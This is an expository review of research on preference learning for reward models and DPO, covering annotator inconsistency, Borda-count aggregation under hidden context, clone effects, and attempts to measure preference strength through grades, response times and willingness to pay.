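
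Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). One PRISM participant rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

The percentages overstate how often people contradict themselves. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two answers weren't identical, so they may have deserved different scores. The rate of test-retest failure also can't be calculated, because the number of identical answers that people rated consistently is missing. Ghafouri and colleagues write that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs, but the earlier version of the paper found only 103 annotators, 26.55% of those it counted, with at least one inconsistent pair. If both figures hold, the median can't include all the annotators,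 because most had no inconsistent pairs and the median would be zero.

The PluriHarms comparison has a similar weakness. The researchers judged three of its seven pairs of requests to be equivalent in meaning and four to differ in severity, but the 15-point criterion counts large gaps as inconsistencies in all seven. According to figures in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" come from annotators who gave the higher rating to the request the researchers considered worse. Without those cases, the share of inconsistent observations is about 20%. A stricter count in the same paper gives 78 inconsistencies, or 11.6% of observations. Of these, 47 are gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent requests, and 31 are gaps of more than 15 points where the annotator gave the higher rating to the request the researchers considered less severe.

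Much then depends on whether the paired requests really are equivalent. On a harmless pair about the education of a bank's executives, only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart. On a pair about interfering with a reactor's controls, 24.2% did, and one person rated the two requests 100 and 0. But annotators also rated one version 14.9 points higher on average. A shift that many people share could come from the wording, or from a difference that they saw and the researchers didn't. On the third pair, about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart. One version explicitly rules out exploiting the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. Elsewhere the researchers treat a stated safe purpose as a reason for a lower rating, so by their own criterion these two requests aren't equivalent. A supplementary survey with 15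 participants and two pairs was too small to settle the question.

### Sorting 44 cases

To find out why ratings were unstable, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM pairs in which the annotator, prompt, answer and model were the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine attitude that had not yet settled. In one case of constructed preference, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could be read as balanced or as evasive. In one of the artifacts, a person gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's words.

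All 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this, and they add that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical from outside. They inferred the type mainly from the content. If they couldn't think of a preference that anyone might hold about an exchange, such as a greeting, they called the unstable rating a non-attitude. They classed all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes and cite this match between content and type as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but much of the match follows from how they assigned the types.

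PRISM's design allows more ordinary explanations for different scores on identical answers. In a conversation's first turn, participants rated up to four answers from different models together, so a plain greeting might score badly next to a livelier one and well next to a broken one. In later turns they rated two answers from a single model, so identical answers could appear side by side. The filter that Ghafouri and colleagues describe doesn't require any time between ratings. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that the slider adds noise because it takes more thought than a simple choice.

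Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are supposed to be most troubling for questions of value, but only 4 of the 44 cases in the sample were value-laden, and none of those was classed as a non-attitude. Scores also don't translate directly into preference labels, since the person who scored an answer 87 and then 54 might have preferred it to its rival both times.

### Do unstable annotators judge harm more mildly?

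Ghafouri and colleagues claim that instability also pushes judgments in one direction. If it were only random, it would mostly require extra labels. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. Annotators with a ratio below the median, whom the paper calls consistent, rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest.

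The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators, who decided by majority vote whether a request was harmful. According to the main text, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests. The appendix reports 17 flipped requests when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. Out of 150 requests, 17 is 11.3% and the combined 28 is 18.7%, so the main text's figure may add the flips from removing inconsistent annotators to those from removing consistent ones.

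The ratio doesn't measure stability, so neither result shows that unstable people are lenient. Li and colleagues designed the requests to range from harmless to plainly harmful, often within one subject. An annotator who reads carefully and gives 10 to a question about how locks work and 90 to a request for help with a burglary has a wide spread within the theme, while someone who gives both 85 has a narrow one. Dividing by a person's usual spread adjusts for how much of the scale they use, but not for how finely they distinguish requests on the same subject. The 13-point gap may therefore reflect a difference between people who condemn whole subjects and people who judge case by case.

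Filtering would change whose values count if it favored strict annotators over lenient ones. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ones. These traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't predict a person's inconsistency from such traits. But a filter could still favor strict annotators without tracking demographics.

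The flips are also less dramatic than they seem, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, where a few votes can change the verdict, and because the simulation has no comparison group in which a random half of the annotators votes.

### Carelessness, or a better noise model

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that their annotators were not simply inattentive, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and handle clear cases consistently, and because instability varies with wording and content. The first point is some evidence against inattention, though a person can pass a check and still misplace a slider later. The link with content is weaker evidence because the researchers classified the cases partly by content.

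Another objection is that existing statistical methods can handle all this, since a reward model could include a separate reliability for each annotator and a separate difficulty for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but answer that the four types call for different treatment and that a standard noise model works badly when errors lean towards leniency. The second point rests on the doubtful variance measure, but the first is stronger, as the following example shows. Suppose 40% of annotators have no opinion and choose at random, while 80% of the others prefer A. A's share is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, exactly what a flip rate of 20% produced earlier. The noise-corrected loss would restore 0.8 in both cases, but that figure described all annotators in the earlier case and describes only the 60% with an opinion in this one. Annotators without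 an opinion may also choose non-randomly, by favoring the longer answer or the one on the left.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking the same annotators again. If 68% firmly prefer A and nobody makes mistakes, everyone repeats their first answer. If 40% choose at random and the rest have firm preferences, 80% of answers match on the second round. If everyone has a firm preference but picks the wrong answer by mistake a fifth of the time, only 68% match. Repeated items would also let researchers estimate the flip rate that the corrected loss requires, provided that annotators don't simply remember their first answers. Repetition wouldn't reveal a consistent bias, since an annotator who never checks links makes the same mistake both times.

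Repeating items to check annotators' consistency costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 50 cents per judgment, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank careful annotators. With 20 repeats, a measured consistency of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Rewording items, retesting after a week or two and interviewing annotators allow a finer diagnosis, but can add half or more to the cost of annotation. Nobody has shown that filtering or weighting labels by these tests produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question.

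## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a preference label but is not part of the reward model's input. The most obvious example is the annotator's identity. Another is the instructions the annotator was given. Half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF record which answer was more helpful and the other half record which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on all of them is not given a label for which kind each one is. Momentary errors of judgment are also hidden context.

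### A minority with more at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company behind it asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else.

Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. The average change is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so users are better off on average if the chatbot mentions it. But if each user picks the answer they prefer, the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, lower than the answer that doesn't.

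A small β enlarges this majority further. At β = 0.1, a policy that began with an even split would end up mentioning the grant about once in a million answers.

The size of the gain does not affect the calculation. If low-income users gained 2 instead of 10, the labels would be the same, even though the average change would be −0.4 and the chatbot would do better to leave the grant out.

### The Borda count

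With two answers, the reward model sides with the majority. With three or more it follows a different voting rule, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average rate of winning against the others:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers and $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks the answers by their Borda counts.

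A single reward model can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 60% to 40%, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that wins a majority against every other. But the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which here is an answer's average win rate against the other two. A's Borda count is 60%. B's is 70%, because 40% of annotators prefer it to A and all of them prefer it to C. C's is 20%, so the reward model scores B highest.

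The proof rests on what happens at the minimum of the loss, where no small change to any answer's score can reduce it further. Setting the derivative for the score of $y$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for $y$, and the right side adds up the real ones. The fitted model therefore matches every answer's real average win rate, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. Because the logistic function is increasing, an answer with a higher score has a higher predicted average. So the scores rank the answers by their real average win rates, which are the Borda counts.

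In the example, the best fit puts B 0.31 above A, and A 1.24 above C.

| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A's two predictions average 60% and B's average 70%, as they should. But the model predicts that most people prefer B to A, when the majority actually prefers A. No set of scores could match all three rows, and the fit matches the averages rather than that majority.

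Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to the mathematician Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan and colleagues added an explanation of what it means for RLHF with hidden context. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty on extreme scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues allow.

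The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward function that can give each answer any score, and a condition on how developers choose the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair is equally likely. Halpern and colleagues allow developers to sample some answers more often than others, as long as they draw the two answers in a pair independently from the same pool. Each opponent then counts in proportion to how often it is drawn.

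Real datasets often break even the relaxed condition. Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and some of NVIDIA's artificial pairs combine a good answer with a deliberately bad one. An answer's win rate then depends partly on which answers it was compared with. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to such data.

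Taking a majority vote on each pair before training also changes the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A ranks first. Most developers who clean their labels by majority vote probably don't realize they are choosing Copeland over Borda.

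### Which answers were in the pool

If the developer drops C from the example, A gets the higher score because annotators prefer it to B by 60 to 40. The ranking changes even though no annotator has changed their mind about A or B, because B's lead came from its wide margins over C.

The ranking of A and B can change even while C remains in the pool. If A and B are equally common, A ranks first when C makes up less than a fifth of the pool, and B ranks first when C makes up more. The choice between A and B then depends on how often the developer's model happened to generate C.

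*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which raising one answer's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Such a small change is enough because those two were almost tied. When all three answers are equally common, making the annotators' choices noisier also reverses the order, even though no annotator's utilities change.

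Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to test how often this might happen outside constructed examples. They estimated how much different groups liked each response option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136 (9%). In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. Survey options such as "very likely" are a poor stand-in for chatbot answers, and the estimates of how much groups liked them come from a statistical model of choice, so the 20% is weak evidence of how often reward models are affected. The results do show that populations with realistic divisions can produce the effect, though most rankings did not change.

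Language models make the problem worse because they tend to produce many versions of a few basic answers. Suppose the pool holds five phrasings of A, five of B and one of C. C makes up 9% of the pool, and A leads. Adding four more paraphrases of C raises its share to 33%, and B leads instead.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Halpern et al., 2025) offers a remedy. The developer places the answers in a space where similar ones lie close together, then weights each answer by the size of the region that is closer to it than to any other answer. Paraphrases share the weight of one region, so adding another hardly changes the scores. Someone still has to decide when two answers count as similar. A general measure of text similarity might rate two replies as near-duplicates if they differ only in whether they mention the Pell Grant.

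### When the scores follow average utility

Borda counts and average utilities sometimes rank answers the same way. A person's utility for an answer is the population's average plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree if the deviations for different answers are independent and follow the same distribution, and a mild technical condition holds. An answer with a higher average then does better against every alternative. Annotators who agree on what is good but misjudge each answer by a random amount of similar size would fit this description.

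The student-aid case doesn't meet this condition. Every user is at the average for the version without the grant, but for the version with it, 80% of users are 2.2 below the average and 20% are 8.8 above. The condition fails whenever an answer matters far more to some people than to others, which is when getting the average right matters most.

A counterexample from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that a reward model can rank the wrong answer first even when a majority prefers the better answer in every pair. Answer X has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Y has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the others, all of whom get nothing from X. Z has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and at least 60% of people prefer the answer with the higher average in each pair. But Y has a Borda count of 65% and X only 60%, because Y beats Z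 by a wider margin than X does. The reward model therefore ranks Y first, although Y's average utility is less than half of X's.

A better algorithm can't fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations that choose between the same two answers. The first answer is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, half the people value the second answer at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the other, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 however many labels are collected, so any method that uses only the pooled choices must rank the answers the same way for both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

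The proof assumes that people always choose what they prefer. Some noise in their choices helps, because people choose less consistently when they care less. If the students followed the Bradley-Terry model, each with their own utilities, those who lose 1 from the grant information would still pick it 27% of the time, and those who gain 10 would pick it almost always. The information would win 41.5% of comparisons instead of 20%. It would still lose overall, and a population in which every user loses about 0.34 would produce the same 41.5%. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ambiguity disappears only if the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with its advantage in utility. The logistic curve flattens out, so a gain of 100 produces almost the same choices as a gain of 10. The resulting worst-case loss in average utility is called distortion.

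The pooled data don't record which labels came from the same person, or the same kind of person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population, given some assumptions about its structure. Shirali and colleagues show how to recover the average utility from a panel with one annotator of each type. Suppose there are two types, one that gains 3 from an answer and one that loses 1, and both follow the Bradley-Terry model. The two annotators agree on choosing the answer 25.6% of the time and on rejecting it 3.5% of the time. The ratio of these rates is about 7.4, and its natural logarithm is 2, exactly the sum of 3 and −1. Dividing by the number of types gives the average utility, 1.

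This method discards the 71% of panels that disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy for the average must discard panels that disagree. The method also relies heavily on noise in annotators' choices. If annotators always chose what they preferred, these two types would never agree, and the developer would have no panels to learn from.

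### Extreme preferences count for less

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile across the annotators' individual rankings. An annotator's favorite answer gets the top percentile whether its utility is 10 or 1,000, so the count doesn't reflect how strongly they prefer it. If an annotator's utilities follow a bell curve, percentiles change quickly in the middle of the range and barely at the ends, so differences in utility among the answers they like or dislike most have little effect on the count.

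This hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of fanatics. Imagine that one user in a hundred gains 1,000 units of utility from seeing propaganda for a cause, while the other 99 each lose 1. The average change is (1,000 − 99)/100, or about 9, so a chatbot that maximized average utility would spread the propaganda. But the propaganda wins only 1% of direct comparisons, so the reward model scores it far below the alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Labels alone can't separate the two cases, because they record that the student who needs the grant and the fanatic are each in the minority, but not how much either stands to gain.

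The Borda count also favors compromise. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries. One group values a long summary at 4, another values a short one at 4, and all three value a medium one at 1. All other values are zero. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one. But if people always choose what they prefer, the medium summary wins two-thirds of comparisons against each of the others, and the reward model ranks it first.

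Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency more neutrally, as a preference for breadth of acceptance over depth of support, though they mention the old complaint that it rewards blandness. There is a good case for the compromise in this example, because a medium summary has some value for every reader, while a short or long one has none for two thirds of them.

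Whether the Borda ranking is a failure therefore depends on whether average utility is the right goal. Shirali and colleagues defend the average partly on technical grounds. Choices reveal a person's utilities only up to an added constant, so a rule such as maximizing the utility of the worst-off person could give different results depending on constants that nobody can observe. A weighted average doesn't have this problem. But they accept that how to combine people's interests is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

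### From the theorem to trained models

DPO follows the same rule. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the answers with the highest Borda counts grow most in probability relative to the reference policy. In both DPO and RLHF, the answer with the highest Borda count may still not be the most likely one after training. In the example with answers A, B and C, B's lead of 0.31 multiplies its odds relative to A by 1.36 at β = 1. If the reference policy gave A three times as often as B, the trained policy would still give A about 2.2 times as often.

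Reward modeling and DPO can give different results in practice. Shirali and colleagues simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text and used their anonymous labels to train 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The reward model's ranking agreed with average utility in 89.6% of test cases, but DPO's in only 67.4%. The researchers also built unanimous panels by drawing new labels for each pair until all three types of annotator agreed. Training on these panels raised the figures to 93.9% and 71.7%, but they would be much harder to build with real annotators.

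The theorem describes neural networks even less closely because they don't store a separate score for every answer. They generalize across prompts, which can reveal some of the hidden context. In HH-RLHF, the annotators who judged helpfulness mostly saw ordinary requests, while those who judged harmlessness mostly saw attempts to provoke bad behavior. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that reward models trained on both halves of the data scored answers by the standard that matched the type of prompt.

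To study the conflict between the two standards, the researchers had to remove this clue. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, then trained reward models on the result. They tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help.

| Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
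|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model prefers the harmful answer a quarter of the time, even though half its labels came from a standard that almost always rejects it. Siththaranjan and colleagues respond with distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of scores for each answer. Their relabeling makes the conflict sharper than it was in the original data, where the prompt usually showed which standard applied. Pooling probably does the most damage when the prompt doesn't show this, as when rich and poor students ask about college in the same words. If a student writes that their family can't afford tuition, the reward model can take that into account.

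Generalization can also break a guarantee that the Borda count provides. If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher Borda count, because it does at least as well against every third answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model fitted to complete data can still rank the preferred answer below the other if its score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. The result holds for Bradley-Terry and a broad family of similar losses.

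The reward model can fail in this way even when suitable weights exist. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes the model that Ge and colleagues use, in which each annotator, like the reward model, ranks answers by a weighted sum of the same features. Any single annotator's weights would therefore put the unanimous pair in the right order. But the loss adds up errors over all pairs, and the same weights determine the score gap in every pair. If many other comparisons pull the weights in another direction, the best overall fit can reverse a pair on which everyone agrees.

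Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. These results prove that such cases exist but don't measure how often they occur in large networks, which can also adjust their features during training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for weighted-sum reward models that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the Bradley-Terry fit. The paper leaves extending the algorithm to non-linear models for future work.

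## Measuring how strongly people prefer one answer

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that how often annotators choose an answer does not show how strongly they prefer it. They compare correcting a spelling mistake with correcting a dangerous error in medical advice. If 99 in 100 annotators choose the corrected answer in each case, a Bradley-Terry model scores both corrected answers 4.6 higher than the originals, even though the spelling correction spares the reader only a moment's irritation and the medical one may keep them out of hospital.

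Choice frequency measures how reliably people can tell which answer is better. That depends on both how much better the answer is and how easy the difference is to see. Anyone can see an obvious typo, but spotting a wrong dose takes some knowledge. If only 80 annotators in 100 choose the answer with the correct dose, its lead in log-odds is 1.39, less than a third of the lead for the answer without the typo.

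Frequencies also stop being informative near 100%. If all of 100 annotators choose the same answer, the true rate could be 97% or 99.99%, which correspond to leads of 3.5 and 9.2 in log-odds. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so nobody observes the rate directly.

Knowing the strength of a preference would help even a developer who only wants to predict choices. *ResponseRank* gives the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B. The developer can infer that this person prefers B to C without asking them to compare the two.

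### What ordinal labels can't settle

Whitfill and Slocum prove that ordinal labels are insufficient however many a developer collects. They consider one evaluator who has preferences between whole language models. If those preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions described earlier, some score $r(x,y)$ exists such that the evaluator always prefers the model with the higher total

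$$U(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The theorem states that no algorithm that sees only which answer is better on each prompt can always find the evaluator's favorite among the models available.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, model B writes the better birthday poem, and the models are otherwise identical. If the evaluator values the better medical answer at 100 and the better poem at 1, model A is better. If the values are reversed, model B is better. In both cases the evaluator prefers the better medical answer and the better poem, so the labels are the same. An algorithm given these labels must return the same model in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

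The theorem is about how one evaluator trades off one prompt against another, not about trade-offs between people. Whitfill and Slocum write that the single preference they have in mind is the developer's. A companion result identifies the information missing from ordinal labels as the scale of each prompt's scores. As with Bradley-Terry scores, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt makes no difference, but multiplying them by ten can change which model is best without changing any ordinal label.

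If one available model gives the best answer to every prompt, the developer doesn't need to know the trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum argue, however, that real training forces trade-offs. They tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. This is weak evidence, since the loss on an example can also rise because of overfitting.

The theorem also assumes labels without noise. If annotators chose at random in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, the frequencies of their choices would reveal the scores, so the practical case against ordinal data rests on examples like the typo and the wrong dose. The theorem also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* cites a 1955 result by Suppes and Winet that a ranking of the differences is enough, under reasonable assumptions, to determine utilities up to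 their unit and zero point. Annotators can provide this kind of information, which ordinary labels lack, without giving a number, for example by saying that correcting the dose matters more than correcting the spelling.

### Grades and ratings

The simplest way to collect strength is to let annotators choose between grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". These grades can distinguish a preference based on a typo from one based on a wrong dose, if annotators notice both errors. But the grades only rank preferences by strength, without specifying how far apart they are. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that developers who use the grades in training usually set these distances by hand. Meta's Llama 2 team, for instance, tried the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades, which makes "significantly better" three times as strong as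 "slightly better".

Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the boundaries between grades from the data. In one version of their model, an annotator perceives the score difference with some logistic noise and reports the grade whose interval contains the perceived difference. The distances between boundaries are then estimated rather than guessed, but they are measured relative to the annotators' inconsistency. If people seldom confuse two neighboring grades, the model puts the boundaries far apart, whether or not people care much about the step between those grades.

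Absolute ratings, where annotators score each answer separately, allow comparisons between answers that nobody saw together, but they have the instability described earlier. Whitfill and Slocum add that 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as 1 out of 5 in any useful sense. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) explains that giving everyone the same scale doesn't make their scores comparable, and that averaging gives more influence to annotators who use larger magnitudes. If one annotator's scores run from 1 to 5 and another's from 3 to 4, the first can shift the average four times as far.

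### Repeated choices and response time

Repeating a comparison can show how stable a person's choice is, but it wouldn't show whether they care more about correcting the wrong dose than the typo, because someone who recognizes both errors picks the corrected version of each every time.

Agreement between different annotators is easier to collect. *ResponseRank* tested several possible signs of preference strength on MultiPref by training reward models to give larger score differences to the pairs marked as stronger. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on an outside benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over a Bradley-Terry model. Using the annotators' own "slight" and "clear" grades raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement seems to be a good guide to which labels are reliable, but it is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer an answer, since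 four people can all have the same mild preference.

The time a person takes to choose may carry more information. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that cognitive experiments have found faster decisions when preferences are stronger. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it favors one option clearly enough. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) writes the accumulated evidence after time $\tau$ as

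$$S(\tau) = \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big)\,\tau + B(\tau)$$

where $B(\tau)$ is a random walk in continuous time. The person chooses $y_1$ when $S$ reaches ½ and $y_0$ when it reaches −½. A large difference in utility pushes $S$ quickly to one boundary, while a small one leaves it drifting about in the middle. With these boundaries, the chance of choosing $y_1$ is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. For a utility difference $d$, the average time is $\tanh(d/2)/(2d)$, which gives the following values.

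| Utility difference | Chooses the better answer | Average time (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

The probability of choosing $y_1$ barely changes between the last two rows, but the average time halves. Subtracting ½ from this probability and dividing by the average time gives the exact utility difference. In the second row, for example, this is 0.3/0.216 = 1.39.

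Real annotators spend most of their time reading, and some read faster than others. *ResponseRank* therefore compared response times only within each annotator's work and between texts of similar length, but still found no useful signal in MultiPref. The researchers suspect that the extra questions each MultiPref annotator had to answer obscured it. A simpler task might give a clearer signal, but response time would still depend on how long a flaw takes to find. A glaring typo takes a second to notice and a wrong dose may take minutes to check, so the preference based on the typo could appear stronger. Annotators who click without reading would also appear to have the strongest preferences.

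### Gambles and money

Economists have two tools that yield ratios instead of rankings. One is to have people choose between lotteries, which *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) shows can reveal which of two improvements a person values more. If an annotator is indifferent between a guaranteed correction of the spelling and a 1% chance of a correction of the dose, the dose correction is worth 100 times as much to them. Harsanyi reports that Arrow and Rawls rejected using such measurements in ethics because they thought the measurements show only attitudes to gambling, but he disagrees. Whitfill and Slocum mention lotteries as future work.

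The other tool is willingness to pay, which Whitfill and Slocum used to build the CardinalPrefs dataset. They drew more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and from Arena. Annotators picked the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. For part of the data, they stated values relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Annotators reported that choosing and stating a value took about 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone. One high value, 6.34, was for getting a proper list of data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message. A low one, 0.13, was for getting the more formal of two acceptable explanations of the nuclear family.

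Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, provided all the labels. One annotator labeled each training pair, and on a small set that several of them judged, they agreed about 67% of the time. The dataset therefore shows that people can give such numbers easily, but it can't show much about how the numbers vary across a population.

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments and another on the bare choices, using the Bradley-Terry loss from DPO for the second. On held-out pairs, the first model's squared error in predicting payments was 56% lower. They conclude that the payments contain information that Bradley-Terry fails to recover from choices. However, the test favors their method because only the first model was trained to predict payments. A model trained to minimize squared error also learns to make cautious guesses where payments are unpredictable, which lowers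 its error even if the amounts are mostly noise. They also object that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution, but the logistic curve in Bradley-Terry describes noise in judging one pair, not how differences vary from pair to pair.

In another of their experiments, a more direct test of the measure, annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts, first prompt by prompt and then as a whole. In 90% of 401 cases, training on the payments favored the model that the annotator preferred overall, compared with 83% for training on the choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the payments favored the right model 92% of the time and training on the choices 33%, with ties counted as right for both. This is the trade-off in the impossibility theorem, and the payments helped to resolve it. The size of the gain is less certain, because Whitfill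 and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

Annotators didn't actually pay, so they could name any amount. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis for the claim that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly. But the goods in such studies are usually things people might buy, and few people have ever bought a better answer to someone else's question. Giving annotators a fixed budget to divide among all the prompts would at least mean that a high value on one left less for the others, and would limit how much they could exaggerate to gain influence. Whitfill and Slocum list this as future work too.

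Even when an annotator's payment is honest, it measures how much they want an answer, which can differ from how much the answer benefits them. Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, warned that people desire things in the hope of satisfactions that never arrive. Conversely, an annotator who doesn't recognize that the wrong dose in an answer is dangerous offers nothing to avoid it, even though avoiding it would be a benefit.

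Payments also depend on wealth. In the student-aid example, mentioning the Pell Grant raised average utility, because 20% of users gained 10 units and the rest lost only 1. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to the richer students and 20 units to the poorer ones. The richer students would pay $1 to avoid the information and the poorer ones only 50 cents to get it. The average payment in favor of mentioning the grant is 0.2 × $0.50 − 0.8 × $1, or minus 70 cents, so the chatbot leaves it out. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they spend. Adding up different people's payments also requires assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everybody.

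### Whether utilities can be compared at all

The problem arises with any unit, not just dollars. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of their choices, including their choices between gambles. Records of people's choices therefore cannot show how many units of one person's utility equal one unit of another's.

In the 1930s Lionel Robbins concluded that comparisons of utility between people rest on value judgments that science can't prove, but he didn't want to stop people from making them. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". An article on Mises Wire, an outlet of the Austrian school of economics, which rejects these comparisons, also concludes that Robbins didn't dismiss them as meaningless. A developer who averages annotators' scores makes such a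 value judgment, usually without stating it.

John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He concedes that the naive idea of welfare as a sum of measurable satisfactions had not withstood criticism, and looks for a better foundation. His theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that society's preferences do too, that society treats people symmetrically, and that it is indifferent whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates the theorem and uses it to justify maximizing average reward in RLHF. Applying the theorem still requires putting individual utilities into a common unit before adding them.

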